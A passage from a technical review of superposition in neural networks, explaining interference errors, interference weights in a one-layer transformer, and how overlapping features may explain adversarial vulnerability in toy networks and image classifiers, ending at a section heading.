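$$\sqrt{k} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

A natural threshold is 0.5, halfway between the correct readings for an absent and a fully active feature. Typical interference reaches this threshold when $k = m/4$, which is 5 active features in 20 dimensions and 250 in 1,000. The table gives a worked example of each kind of error, with every overlap set to its typical size.

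| | 20 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each active feature | ±0.22 | ±0.03 |
| Active features | 5 | 250 |
| Features that raise / lower the reading | 4 / 1 | 135 / 115 |
| Reading of the absent feature | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Removals that bring it below 0.5 | any 1 of the 4 | any 5 of the 135 |
| Number of such smallest repairs | 4 | about 347 million |

In the small network, an analyst can list four features and report that removing any one of them corrects the error. None of the four is defective, but the list is short and useful. In the large network, the corresponding list has 135 features. Removing five of them corrects the error only because the reading is barely over the threshold, and it doesn't matter which five, as with the pixels of an attacked photograph.

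Percentages don't help either. The 135 upward contributions add up to 4.27 and the 115 downward ones to −3.64, so the upward contributions make up 675% of the final reading. The analyst could just as well attribute the error to too few downward contributions, because five more would also have corrected it.

Small networks can fail with fewer active features than the threshold calculation suggests. In 20 dimensions, about 1 in 95 pairs of random directions overlaps by more than +0.5, so on average one of the other 99 features can trigger a false reading of a given feature by itself. Inputs with two active features are also far more common than inputs with five. If each of the 100 features is active 1% of the time, always at full strength, about nine in ten misreadings of a given absent feature happen when only one, two or three others are active. In 1,000 dimensions, an overlap of 0.5 would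 be 16 times the typical size, which practically never happens by chance.

The figure of 250 applies to a feature the analyst picks in advance. A wide layer may store 100,000 features, and an error in any of them could matter. With 14 active features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical interference is only 0.12, but about one absent feature in 84,000 still gets a reading above 0.5. On average, slightly more than one of the 100,000 readings is wrong. The misread feature is the one whose overlaps with the active features happened to add up to more than 0.5, an average of about +0.036 each. This error has 14 contributors, which is more than a typical error in the small network has but far fewer than 250, and none of them stands out.

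### Overlaps and the loss of language models

Interference may also determine how quickly models improve as they grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features, some more frequent than others, and varied its width. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. Strong decay made the network drop rare features, but it stored nearly all of them when training instead pushed the feature directions towards length one.

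When the network drops features, its loss is roughly the total frequency of the dropped ones, so the benefit of extra width depends on the data. When it stores nearly everything, the loss comes mainly from overlaps. An active feature adds an error to the output for each absent feature, proportional to the overlap between the two, and the training loss squares that error. The average squared overlap of many directions in $m$ dimensions is about $1/m$, so doubling the width should halve the loss. Liu and colleagues found this for several different distributions of feature frequency. The exception is when the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1.5, a very steep decline. The loss then falls faster than $1/m$, roughly as $m^{-2(\alpha - 1)}$.

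Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the token's row in the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits. These models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens and widths ($m$) of at most a few thousand. Squared overlaps between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. After subtracting a constant for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, they found that the loss fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply $m^{-0.88 \pm 0.06}$.

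The overlap measurement is a weak test, because random directions would pass it too. The loss exponent is more informative, but it is slightly too low for an exact $1/m$ law, and other processes could produce a similar number. Wider models are usually deeper as well, and Liu and colleagues expect the transformer layers to contribute some loss that their toy model leaves out. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fit doesn't identify the mechanism. If overlaps do cause much of the loss, wider models make fewer of these errors, but each remaining error tends to have more contributors. An error typically takes $m/4$ active features, and that number grows with the width $m$.

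### Computing with noisy readings

A network also has to combine the features it stores, which creates more ways for interference to cause errors. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how one layer can compute the logical AND of every pair of stored features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to two particular features approximates their AND. Other active features also set off some of these neurons, but averaging keeps the error at about $1/\sqrt{m}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

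These outputs don't fail independently. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler design in which each AND has its own output unit, which adds the readings of its two features and compares the total with a threshold. The readings carry interference of order $\sqrt{k/m}$, as above. Without interference, the total would be 2 when both features are present and at most 1 otherwise, which suggests a threshold of 1.5. When the number of active features $k$ is small compared with the number of stored features $n$ (on a logarithmic scale), Li and colleagues proved that all the outputs are almost certainly correct once the width exceeds about $8k \ln n$. The *average* number of wrong outputs falls to zero only above $16k \ln n$. Between these two widths, errors are rare but come in large batches, because every AND that involves a badly misread feature uses the same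 bad reading. Such a batch can be traced to that one reading, although the error in the reading may be the sum of many small overlaps.

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to nearly 2 divides both widths by four. Pairs with one active feature far outnumber pairs with two, so the larger safety margin should guard against false alarms. The negative biases in the toy model also guard against false alarms.

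The noise can grow over several layers, since each layer starts from readings that are already slightly wrong. Hänni and colleagues note that stacking their AND layers could make the error grow exponentially with depth. After each computing layer, they insert a correction layer that rounds the readings and reduces the error to a small fraction of its previous size. With these corrections, a network of width about $n^{2/3}s^2$ (again ignoring logarithmic factors) can imitate a logic circuit $n$ gates wide and of almost any practical depth, as long as at most $s$ gates are active at each level, though it still fails on a few inputs. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) contains a different construction in which every intended 1 comes out at 3/4 or more and every intended 0 at 1/4 or less. A threshold between layers restores the exact values, so no error builds up.

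The most detailed account of how the noise travels is in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. Its network has $m$ neurons per layer and holds $T$ small circuits of $c$ neurons each. At most $z$ circuits are active on any input. The circuits have more neurons in total than the network does, so they must share. An active circuit's signal leaks into inactive circuits that use some of the same neurons, and in the next layer part of the leaked signal returns to the active circuits as noise. The weights of an inactive circuit are still there, so the noise grows with the total number of circuits. Up to a constant factor, its typical size is

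$$\sqrt{\frac{zTc^2}{m^2}}$$

For 1,000 neurons per layer, circuits of 4 neurons and 5 active circuits, this reaches 0.5 at about 3,100 circuits. Doubling the width allows four times as many circuits. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, so a layer reaches its limit on computation long before its limit on storage. The noise that returns to active circuits first appears in the second layer, so experiments with a single computing layer will miss it.

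This construction assumes that small disturbances have no effect on inactive circuits. Without this assumption, each layer would multiply the error by about $\sqrt{Tc/m}$, which is 3.5 in the example, and four layers would multiply it by about 150. In an earlier version of the construction, errors grew too much over multiple layers.

All of this work shows what a network could do with well-chosen weights, and most of the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors that may be enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that one logarithmic factor in Hänni and colleagues' simplest construction is about 25 billion for a million features. Evidence that trained networks correct errors in this way is limited. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence, a study of GPT-2 Small in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output.

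Correction would, however, greatly affect which components appear responsible for an error. Suppose 250 small contributions push the reading of an absent feature to 0.6, and the next layer rounds it to 1. Later layers would then receive a false signal at full strength. Activation patching in a later layer would find one feature that carries the whole error, and erasing it would correct the output. Patching before the rounding step would find 250 contributors that each matter very little. Both results would be accurate, but only the result from before the rounding step would help explain how the error arose.

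### When overlaps help

The threshold calculation assumes that features occur independently and overlap with random signs. Features in real text are correlated, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that overlaps between correlated features can improve a reading. They trained the same kind of ReLU network on Wikipedia passages. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to compress and recover it. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and their learned directions overlapped positively, so the presence of one helped the network recover the other. The twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they often occur with.

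Suppose, as an extreme case, that two words always occur together in training, and the network stores both along the same direction in one dimension, each with a squared length of 1/2. When both are present, each word's reading gets 1/2 from the word itself and 1/2 from interference by the other, so both readings are exactly 1. The two squared lengths add up to 1, whereas two separate directions of length one would have a total of 2.

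Storing $n$ features and filtering out the interference takes a total squared length of about $n$, while relying on correlations takes only about $m$. Weight decay penalises length, so it favours the second solution. In the Wikipedia experiment, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Strong weight decay had made Liu and colleagues' network drop features instead, but their features were independent, so the network had no correlations to use.

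Elhage and colleagues had already seen part of this pattern in networks that put correlated features at right angles where there was room and side by side where there wasn't. Prieto and colleagues tested a ReLU network on twelve features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in the same circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. The two strategies can also coexist. Correlations never predict every word exactly, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove much of the harmful interference that remains.

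With helpful overlaps, errors come from unusual combinations of features rather than from inputs with many active features. In the two-word example, a passage that mentions Christmas without December gives a reading of 1/2 for both words, when the correct readings are 1 for "Christmas" and 0 for "December". This happens even though only one feature is active. Removing "Christmas" removes the false reading for "December" entirely, but the overlap that causes the false reading also makes the usual readings correct.

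Correlation also makes the figure of 250 active features for wide layers less reassuring. The sum of $k$ contributions grows as $\sqrt{k}$ if their signs are random, but as $k$ if they all have the same sign. If five active features each overlap with an absent related feature by +0.1, the absent feature's reading is 0.5 in a layer of any width. An overlap of 0.1 is about three times the typical size in 1,000 dimensions. It would be unusual between unrelated features, but networks that cluster related features produce such overlaps systematically. Even a very wide network can therefore make interference errors with only a few contributors, and those contributors will tend to be close in meaning to the misread feature.

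## A one-layer language model with connections that only do harm

Overlapping directions disturb the connections between features as well as the readings of single features. A network that passes many features through a few dimensions can't set the strength of each connection separately, so some connections only make its predictions worse. Researchers at Anthropic found one such connection in a small language model. They identified the two features it connects and showed that it never helps, but it has almost no effect on the model's output.

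### How weights interfere

Suppose one layer stores feature $j$ along the unit vector $u_j$, and the next layer reads feature $i$ along the unit vector $v_i$. A weight matrix $W$ carries activations from the first layer to the second. The effective connection from $j$ to $i$ is a virtual weight, $V_{ij} = v_i \cdot W u_j$, which is how much the reading of $i$ changes when the activation of $j$ rises by 1.

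If features didn't have to share dimensions, the network could give every pair its ideal weight $W^*_{ij}$, which might be zero for most pairs. A note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes what happens when a network has to fit the whole table of ideal weights into $W$. Reading one entry back gives

$$V_{ij} = W^*_{ij} + \sum_{(k,l) \neq (i,j)} W^*_{kl}\,(v_i \cdot v_k)(u_l \cdot u_j)$$

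Olah calls this weight superposition. Every other ideal weight also contributes to the entry, multiplied by the overlaps at its two ends. If any two different features overlap by 0.2, an ideal weight that shares one feature with the pair contributes 20% of its value, and one that shares neither contributes 4%. These contributions can give a pair a large virtual weight even when its ideal weight is zero, so an analyst who has identified every feature correctly will still see connections that serve no purpose.

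The three features that share a plane are a small example. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own reading and 0 to the other two, but because their directions overlap, the six weights that should be 0 are −1/2. No arrangement of the three directions in the plane would make all six 0.

Leaks can also help. If "dog" and "puppy" should both raise the score of "bark" and their directions overlap, each ideal weight strengthens the other. Olah's note contrasted this with feature superposition, which always seemed harmful, but Prieto and colleagues later found that overlaps between features can help too.

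### Two definitions and a toy test

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives two definitions of an interference weight. The first defines interference as the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value. Under the second, a virtual weight is real if ablating it raises the loss, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a useful connection has an ideal weight of 1 and a virtual weight of 0.7. Under the first definition, the difference of −0.3 is interference. Under the second, the whole weight is real, because removing it would make the model worse. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic's largest feature dictionaries contain more than ten million features, and even ten million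 have 100 trillion pairs.

Olah and colleagues trained the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The virtual weight from each feature to its own reading was clearly positive in both runs, but the other virtual weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly between runs and the interference weights still didn't. The task determines the real weights, while the interference weights depend on how the features happen to share the 20 dimensions.

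Size alone separates real weights from interference weights in this network, but not in an earlier one-layer language model that Anthropic had studied. Olah and colleagues reproduced the difficulty in a toy network that squeezes 128 features into 16 dimensions and has to compute connections between different features instead of copying each one. The ideal table of weights has about 200 nonzero entries out of 16,384. Some interference weights are as large as real ones, so no cut-off on size can separate them, as Shi and colleagues point out. The overlap disappeared when Olah and colleagues trained the network to convergence, and they presented all these results as preliminary.

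Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), an outside group, have since reproduced the second network in *Matryoshka attribution*. The one change they needed was to keep the compressing matrix fixed during training. They also objected that ablating one weight at a time misses joint effects. Their method learns to rank all the weights so that the network performs as well as possible when only the top-ranked ones are kept, whatever the cutoff. When they removed enough low-ranked weights together, the loss fell below that of the intact network, so the interference weights do measurable damage as a group, at least in this toy network.

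### Expanding a small transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and computer code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, with four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It has no normalisation step, so the researchers could multiply out the matrices along each path exactly.

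Because MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, Turner and colleagues replaced them with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input using only a few of its 4,096 features at a time. They added the transcoder's errors back as a separate term, so the expanded model gives the same outputs as the original. The expansion has six families of virtual weights. Five start from a token or a position in the text, and the sixth starts from MLP features.

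| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to next-token logit | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to MLP feature | 21.0 million |
| MLP feature to next-token logit | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position to next-token logit, through each head | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to MLP feature, through each head | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions to attention score, in each head | 104.9 million |

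That makes about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 for every original parameter. The direct connections from tokens to next-token logits, for example, form a table of 16.8 million entries, which the model generates from two matrices with only 2.1 million numbers in total.

### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes some academic paper titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to each logit, and none of them ranks "E" first:

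- The direct path, from the current token and its position, gives its highest score to " Mrs".
- The attention path gives its highest score to "ely", in lower case, although the word so far is in capitals.
- The MLP path gives its highest score to "ATION", which would produce ACETYLCHOLINATION, not a real technical term.

"E" has the highest logit because all three paths score it fairly high. Suppose each path adds 2 to the logit of "E", adds 4 to its own top token and subtracts 1 from the top tokens of the other two paths. "E" then totals 6 and each of the other three tokens totals 2. The right answer comes from the sum of the paths rather than any one of them, and a wrong answer can also arise without any single component being responsible.

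The largest virtual weight from "IN" itself to any next-token logit raises the score of "utions". This looks like a mistake, but a strange connection might be useful in some context the analyst hasn't thought of, so Turner and colleagues measured two things about it.

A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities, whether good or bad. For a weight $w$ from the current token to one next-token logit, the formula is

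$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p(1-p)\right]$$

Here $s$ is 1 when the source token is present and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the probability the model gives the target token, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes a large weight ineffective if other paths keep its target very unlikely. For example, when the source is present, a weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in a million contributes 0.0000045. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 20% contributes 0.02, over 4,000 times as much.

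Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, measured in nats. For the same kind of weight, removal changes the loss on a single occurrence of the source token by

$$\Delta \ell = \ln\left(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-w})\right) + \begin{cases} w & \text{if the target comes next} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

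In the model's training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so the second term is always zero. The first term is negative for any positive $w$. Removing the weight would therefore lower the loss every time "IN" appears in the training set.

The weight is also only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which does follow "IN" more often. The other top entries were also plausible continuations in capitals.

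Turner and colleagues attribute the "utions" weight to compression, because nothing would make it large if training could set each virtual weight separately. They did not train the expanded model to check this. The model's loss was still falling when training ended, so more training might have shrunk some harmful weights. But the toy networks still had interference weights after full training, so more training is unlikely to remove all the harmful weights from the language model.

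Large weights are sometimes informative. One MLP feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights already point to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another feature responds to the ends of French words, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful in that context. Sorting by effectiveness moved them down the ranking, although other harmful weights stayed mixed in with the helpful ones.

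Two large connections can also cancel. One feature responds to line breaks in blocks of code, but its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text. Attention delivers a nearly opposite signal about position, so the two add up to a roughly constant amount, and an analyst who ranked connections by size would mistakenly blame position for the feature's errors. The incoming weights that affect the feature most are mainly negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention detects the surrounding code, and the negative weights keep the feature from responding strongly to whitespace that isn't a line break.

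### A little harm from each of many weights

To see whether "IN" was typical, Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness for 1,111 weights drawn from all six families. The least effective weights had almost no average effect on the loss. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together. The most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

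This is to be expected from training. A harmful weight with a large effect on the output also has a large effect on the loss, so training puts strong pressure on it but almost none on weights like "utions".

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Most of the rest were slightly harmful on average, though many of their effects were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. Few weights are as one-sided as "utions". Even weights that clearly help on average tend to hurt on some batches of text, and it takes a lot of data to tell which effect is larger.

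The individual effects are tiny, but they accumulate over connections, as they did over pixels and features in the earlier cases. In the sample, the harmful averages add up to 0.0000112 nats and the helpful ones to 0.000144. Scaling up to all 331 million weights gives roughly 0.5 nats of harm and 6 nats of help. The figure for help is about the right size, because the trained model's loss of 3.38 is 4.94 nats below that of guessing uniformly. The calculation is crude because it ignores joint effects, a few large weights dominate the sums, and measurement noise inflates both. Still, it suggests that harmful weights could account for a noticeable part of the model's loss, even though a typical one adds only a few billionths of a nat.

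Turner and colleagues couldn't remove all the harmful weights to test this, because computing helpfulness for every weight is too expensive. They removed the least effective weights instead:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.01 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.07 | 50 million |

A rise of 0.01 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1% less probability. So most of the connections barely matter, but the 50 million left after the deepest cut are still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1% of the connections, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance fell badly.

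### Why deleting the connection isn't a repair

The "utions" weight exists only in the expanded model, although it seems to be what an analyst looking for a faulty component wants, an identifiable connection that only does harm. Turner and colleagues note that removing one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

In the original, the weight is the dot product of two 256-number vectors, the encoding of "IN" and the output vector of "utions". An engineer could set it to zero by changing the encoding of "IN", but about 82,000 virtual weights depend on that encoding. The smallest sufficient change subtracts the encoding's component along the output vector of "utions". This also changes the score of every other next token after "IN", in proportion to the overlap between its output vector and that of "utions".

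If those vectors had equal lengths and random directions, a typical overlap would be 1/16, so each of the other 4,095 scores would change by about 6% of the weight removed. The squares of these side effects would add up to 16 times the square of the correction. Some side effects would help and others would hurt. Removing the harmful "utions" connection would therefore also change thousands of other connections that the model needs.

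A list of interference weights is also little help in explaining any particular error. In the ACETYLCHOLINE example, the model answered correctly despite the harmful weight because other paths suppressed "utions", as they do whenever "IN" appears in ordinary text.

### Looking for better units

Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference would leave a sparse model that people could read directly. Their measurements suggest that no ranking of these particular weights would produce such a model without some loss of performance. Tens of percent of the sampled weights are helpful with statistical confidence, or tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model. If some loss is acceptable, an estimated 2.43% of the weights would keep 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% would keep 99%. Both estimates again ignore joint effects.

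They suspect that the basis is the obstacle, since the same model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. Tokens might combine into groups such as languages or parts of speech, and a few connections between groups could then replace thousands between tokens. Their current units can be improved, because several transcoder features are polysemantic and the attention heads probably are too.

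Parameter decomposition is one possible way to find better units. It splits the trained weights into simple pieces, few of which should matter on any one input. Shi and colleagues describe a version that split 28 million parameters of a four-layer language model into 38,912 pieces. Only about 6,500 to 7,000 were in use, and that number barely changed when they allowed more or fewer pieces. However, removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still changed the model's output drastically. Nobody has tested whether the method separates real weights from interference in a network where both are known.

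There is also reason to doubt that it can, because these methods assume that the weights for different mechanisms add up, which isn't always true. In an example from Olah and colleagues, two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and the network has to double each of them. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding up a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4.

Another approach is to avoid dense connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights at exactly zero. Their circuits for particular tasks are roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Such a model may be easier to diagnose, but its circuits don't explain the errors of an existing dense model. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication in which the small circuits were sometimes unfaithful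 to the model's computation.

### Can alignment research ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues ask whether interference weights matter to alignment, that is, to whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. If these weights are only noise, an analyst studying a model's goals could ignore them and examine the real weights. Olah and colleagues think this is quite likely, or at least that interference weights matter much less than real weights for alignment. But they are not fully convinced, and they say that whether a whole model can be understood through its weights may depend on the answer.

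The results from the small transformer support them for ordinary text, where the most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful. But effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over text like the training data, and a weight's effect on a particular input depends on the other paths. Suppose the "utions" weight is 3. It hardly matters when the probability of "utions" after "IN" is one in a million. If an unusual input raised that probability to 50% through other paths, the weight would be 250,000 times as effective by the formula above, and it could decide the output.

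Such inputs may be extremely rare in ordinary text, but an attacker can search for them. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. If that is right, an attacker could exploit weights that have little effect on average.

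## Image classifiers attacked through overlapping features

An attacker can exploit overlaps between features even when each overlap is small. Many features unrelated to the attacker's target still overlap with it slightly. The attacker raises those with a positive overlap and lowers those with a negative one, so every small change pushes the target's reading in the same direction. The attack on a linear classifier chose the sign of each pixel's change in the same way. Superposition would help explain why a network responds to irrelevant changes, since it arises when the network has too little room to keep its features apart.

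Experiments on small networks support this mechanism well. The evidence from image classifiers is weaker, and a rival account blames patterns in the data.

### How the overlaps add up

The toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions is a convenient place to work out what the attacker gains. Suppose every feature direction has length one and the directions spread out as evenly as possible, so that a typical overlap is 0.20. The attacker may change the input by a vector of length $\eta$. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading of feature $j$ is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its overlap with $j$. The most effective change to input $i$ is therefore proportional to $W_i \cdot W_j$, and the reading rises by

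$$\Delta = \eta\sqrt{\sum_i (W_i \cdot W_j)^2} = \eta\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

where $n/m$ is the number of features per dimension. That comes to $2.24\eta$ here, compared with $\eta$ in a network that gives each feature its own dimension. The target's own input supplies only $0.45\eta$. The other $1.79\eta$ comes from 99 unrelated inputs that contribute about $0.018\eta$ each, so an attacker who had to leave one of them alone would lose less than 1% of the effect. With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the rise would be $10\eta$, and 99% of it would come from unrelated features.

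Ordinary inputs rarely produce such a sum, and training sets the network's negative biases to remove only the small sums that they do produce.

Elhage and colleagues measured the effect in their toy networks. They limited each attack to a tenth of the average input's length, calculated the best attack on every feature, and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to guess how much of the problem superposition causes in practice. An attacker can change each feature separately in the toy network but can only change pixels in an image classifier, and there may be no small pixel change that produces the required mix of features.

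### Interventions in both directions

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis extended the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy networks of the same size on data that ranged from all features active to one in ten active. As the data became sparser, superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples both increased.

The one exception was a dip in vulnerability where features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but they suspect that some arrangements are easier to attack than others with the same number of features per dimension. In an opposite pair, each feature overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative, so the ReLU may block much of the interference that an attacker could otherwise use.

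The experiments also tested the reverse effect, whether training a network to resist attacks reduces the overlap between its features. Networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In one pair compared closely, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one.

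Neither intervention isolates superposition completely. Making the data sparser also makes the network learn more features, which might help an attacker however the network arranges them. Gorton and Lewis reply that sparse inputs leave fewer ReLUs open, which should make attacks harder, so the change in the data would hide a link between superposition and vulnerability rather than create one. Adversarial training leaves the clean data unchanged, but it targets vulnerability directly, so superposition could fall as a side effect without causing the improvement.

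Gorton and Lewis, like Elhage and colleagues, estimate features per dimension from the squared size of the weights. This measure is sound in the toy network because the same matrix stores and reads features, which fixes the scale. It doesn't carry over to an image classifier. In most ReLU networks, an engineer could double one layer's weights and halve the next layer's without changing the output, so the estimate would be meaningless.

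### A proxy for superposition in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition in image classifiers indirectly, using the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on activations from versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs to resist attacks of different strengths. Activations that pack more features into the same space should be harder to reconstruct from a few active features, so they treated a lower error as a sign of less superposition. With the same number of active features allowed, the error was consistently lower for the more robust networks.

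Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause for this, but adversarial training may make activations less varied, and less varied activations are easier to reconstruct regardless of how the features overlap. They standardised the activations, which equalises their scale but doesn't remove correlations between them.

They also counted active autoencoder features on clean and attacked images. An attack that takes repeated gradient steps raised the count in the last stage from 126 to 351. A single-step attack, which usually succeeds less often, raised it only to 128. The increase to 351 fits the idea of many small contributions, although any unusual image might activate more features than the photographs used to train the autoencoder.

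*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used a different proxy and got a different result. The researchers calculated an effective number of features from the entropy of the autoencoder's activity, so that a rarely active feature counts for less than a common one. They reasoned that if superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower this number. Adversarial training lowered it for hard tasks and narrow networks but raised it for easy tasks and wide networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The rise disappeared when they made the network a quarter as wide.

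So a network can become more robust while representing more features, at least by this measure, which counts against a simple rule that fewer features mean more robustness. Interference could still be a cause, because the measure doesn't capture the angles between features, and a network could add features in directions that are of little use to an attacker. Bereska and colleagues leave the causal connection open.

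Huang and colleagues (2022) found that deep and narrow networks were harder to attack than shallow and wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. This has prompted a further objection to the superposition account, because narrow layers should force features closer together and make a network easier to attack. In an online exchange, Xander Davies questioned whether the account predicts this, since two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition. A reply argued that a thin layer has to hold more information per neuron if it represents as much about each image as a wide one. The dispute depends on how a network divides its features among its layers, which can't be determined from robustness scores.

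### The best attack on a compressed classifier

Each class has a known direction in a classifier's last layer, so no proxy is needed there. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used these directions to predict attacks from the overlaps between classes in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

They began with an artificial task. Each input number is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the inputs $x$ into $m$ numbers $h = W_e x$, then computes the logits $z = W_d h$. They could recompute the correct class after any change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct one didn't.

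Let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the rows of $W_d$ for the source class and the target class. A change $\delta$ to the input raises the target's logit relative to the source's by

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\delta = g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

For a fixed length $\epsilon$, the dot product $g \cdot \delta$ is largest when $\delta$ points along $g$. The best attack is therefore

$$\delta^* = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

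and it shifts the difference between the logits by $\epsilon\|g\|$. The trained networks stored and read each class along nearly the same direction. Evidence for a third class therefore changes in proportion to how much more that class overlaps with the target than with the source.

In an example from the paper, three classes share a plane. Class 1 points along $(1, 0)$, class 2 along $(0, 1)$ and class 3 halfway between them. An attacker who wants to turn class 1 into class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3, because class 3 overlaps equally with both. If class 3 points along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, it overlaps positively with class 1 and negatively with class 2. The attacker then lowers the evidence for class 3 by more than they change the evidence for class 1 or class 2. The shift toward class 2 grows from $1.41\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$, and half of the larger shift comes from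 class 3. The average size of the overlaps is the same in both arrangements, so a single measure of the amount of superposition could not predict the difference.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted radius. The cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The average similarity for random changes was zero.

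The high similarity is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. In a linear network, $g$ is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, so a method that follows gradients should find something close to it with or without superposition. Shi and colleagues make the related point that the attack formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Attacks that don't use the network's gradients are a better test, and two such methods had similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

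Removing the compression is more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no successful attack. The researchers also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured how many inputs the network classified correctly under attack:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
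| Accuracy with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, no attacks succeed, but accuracy is still below 100%, possibly because this measure also counts mistakes on clean inputs and changes that alter the correct class. Having more classes doesn't by itself explain the decline, since ten classes in five dimensions held up better than four classes in two.

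### Why attacks transfer

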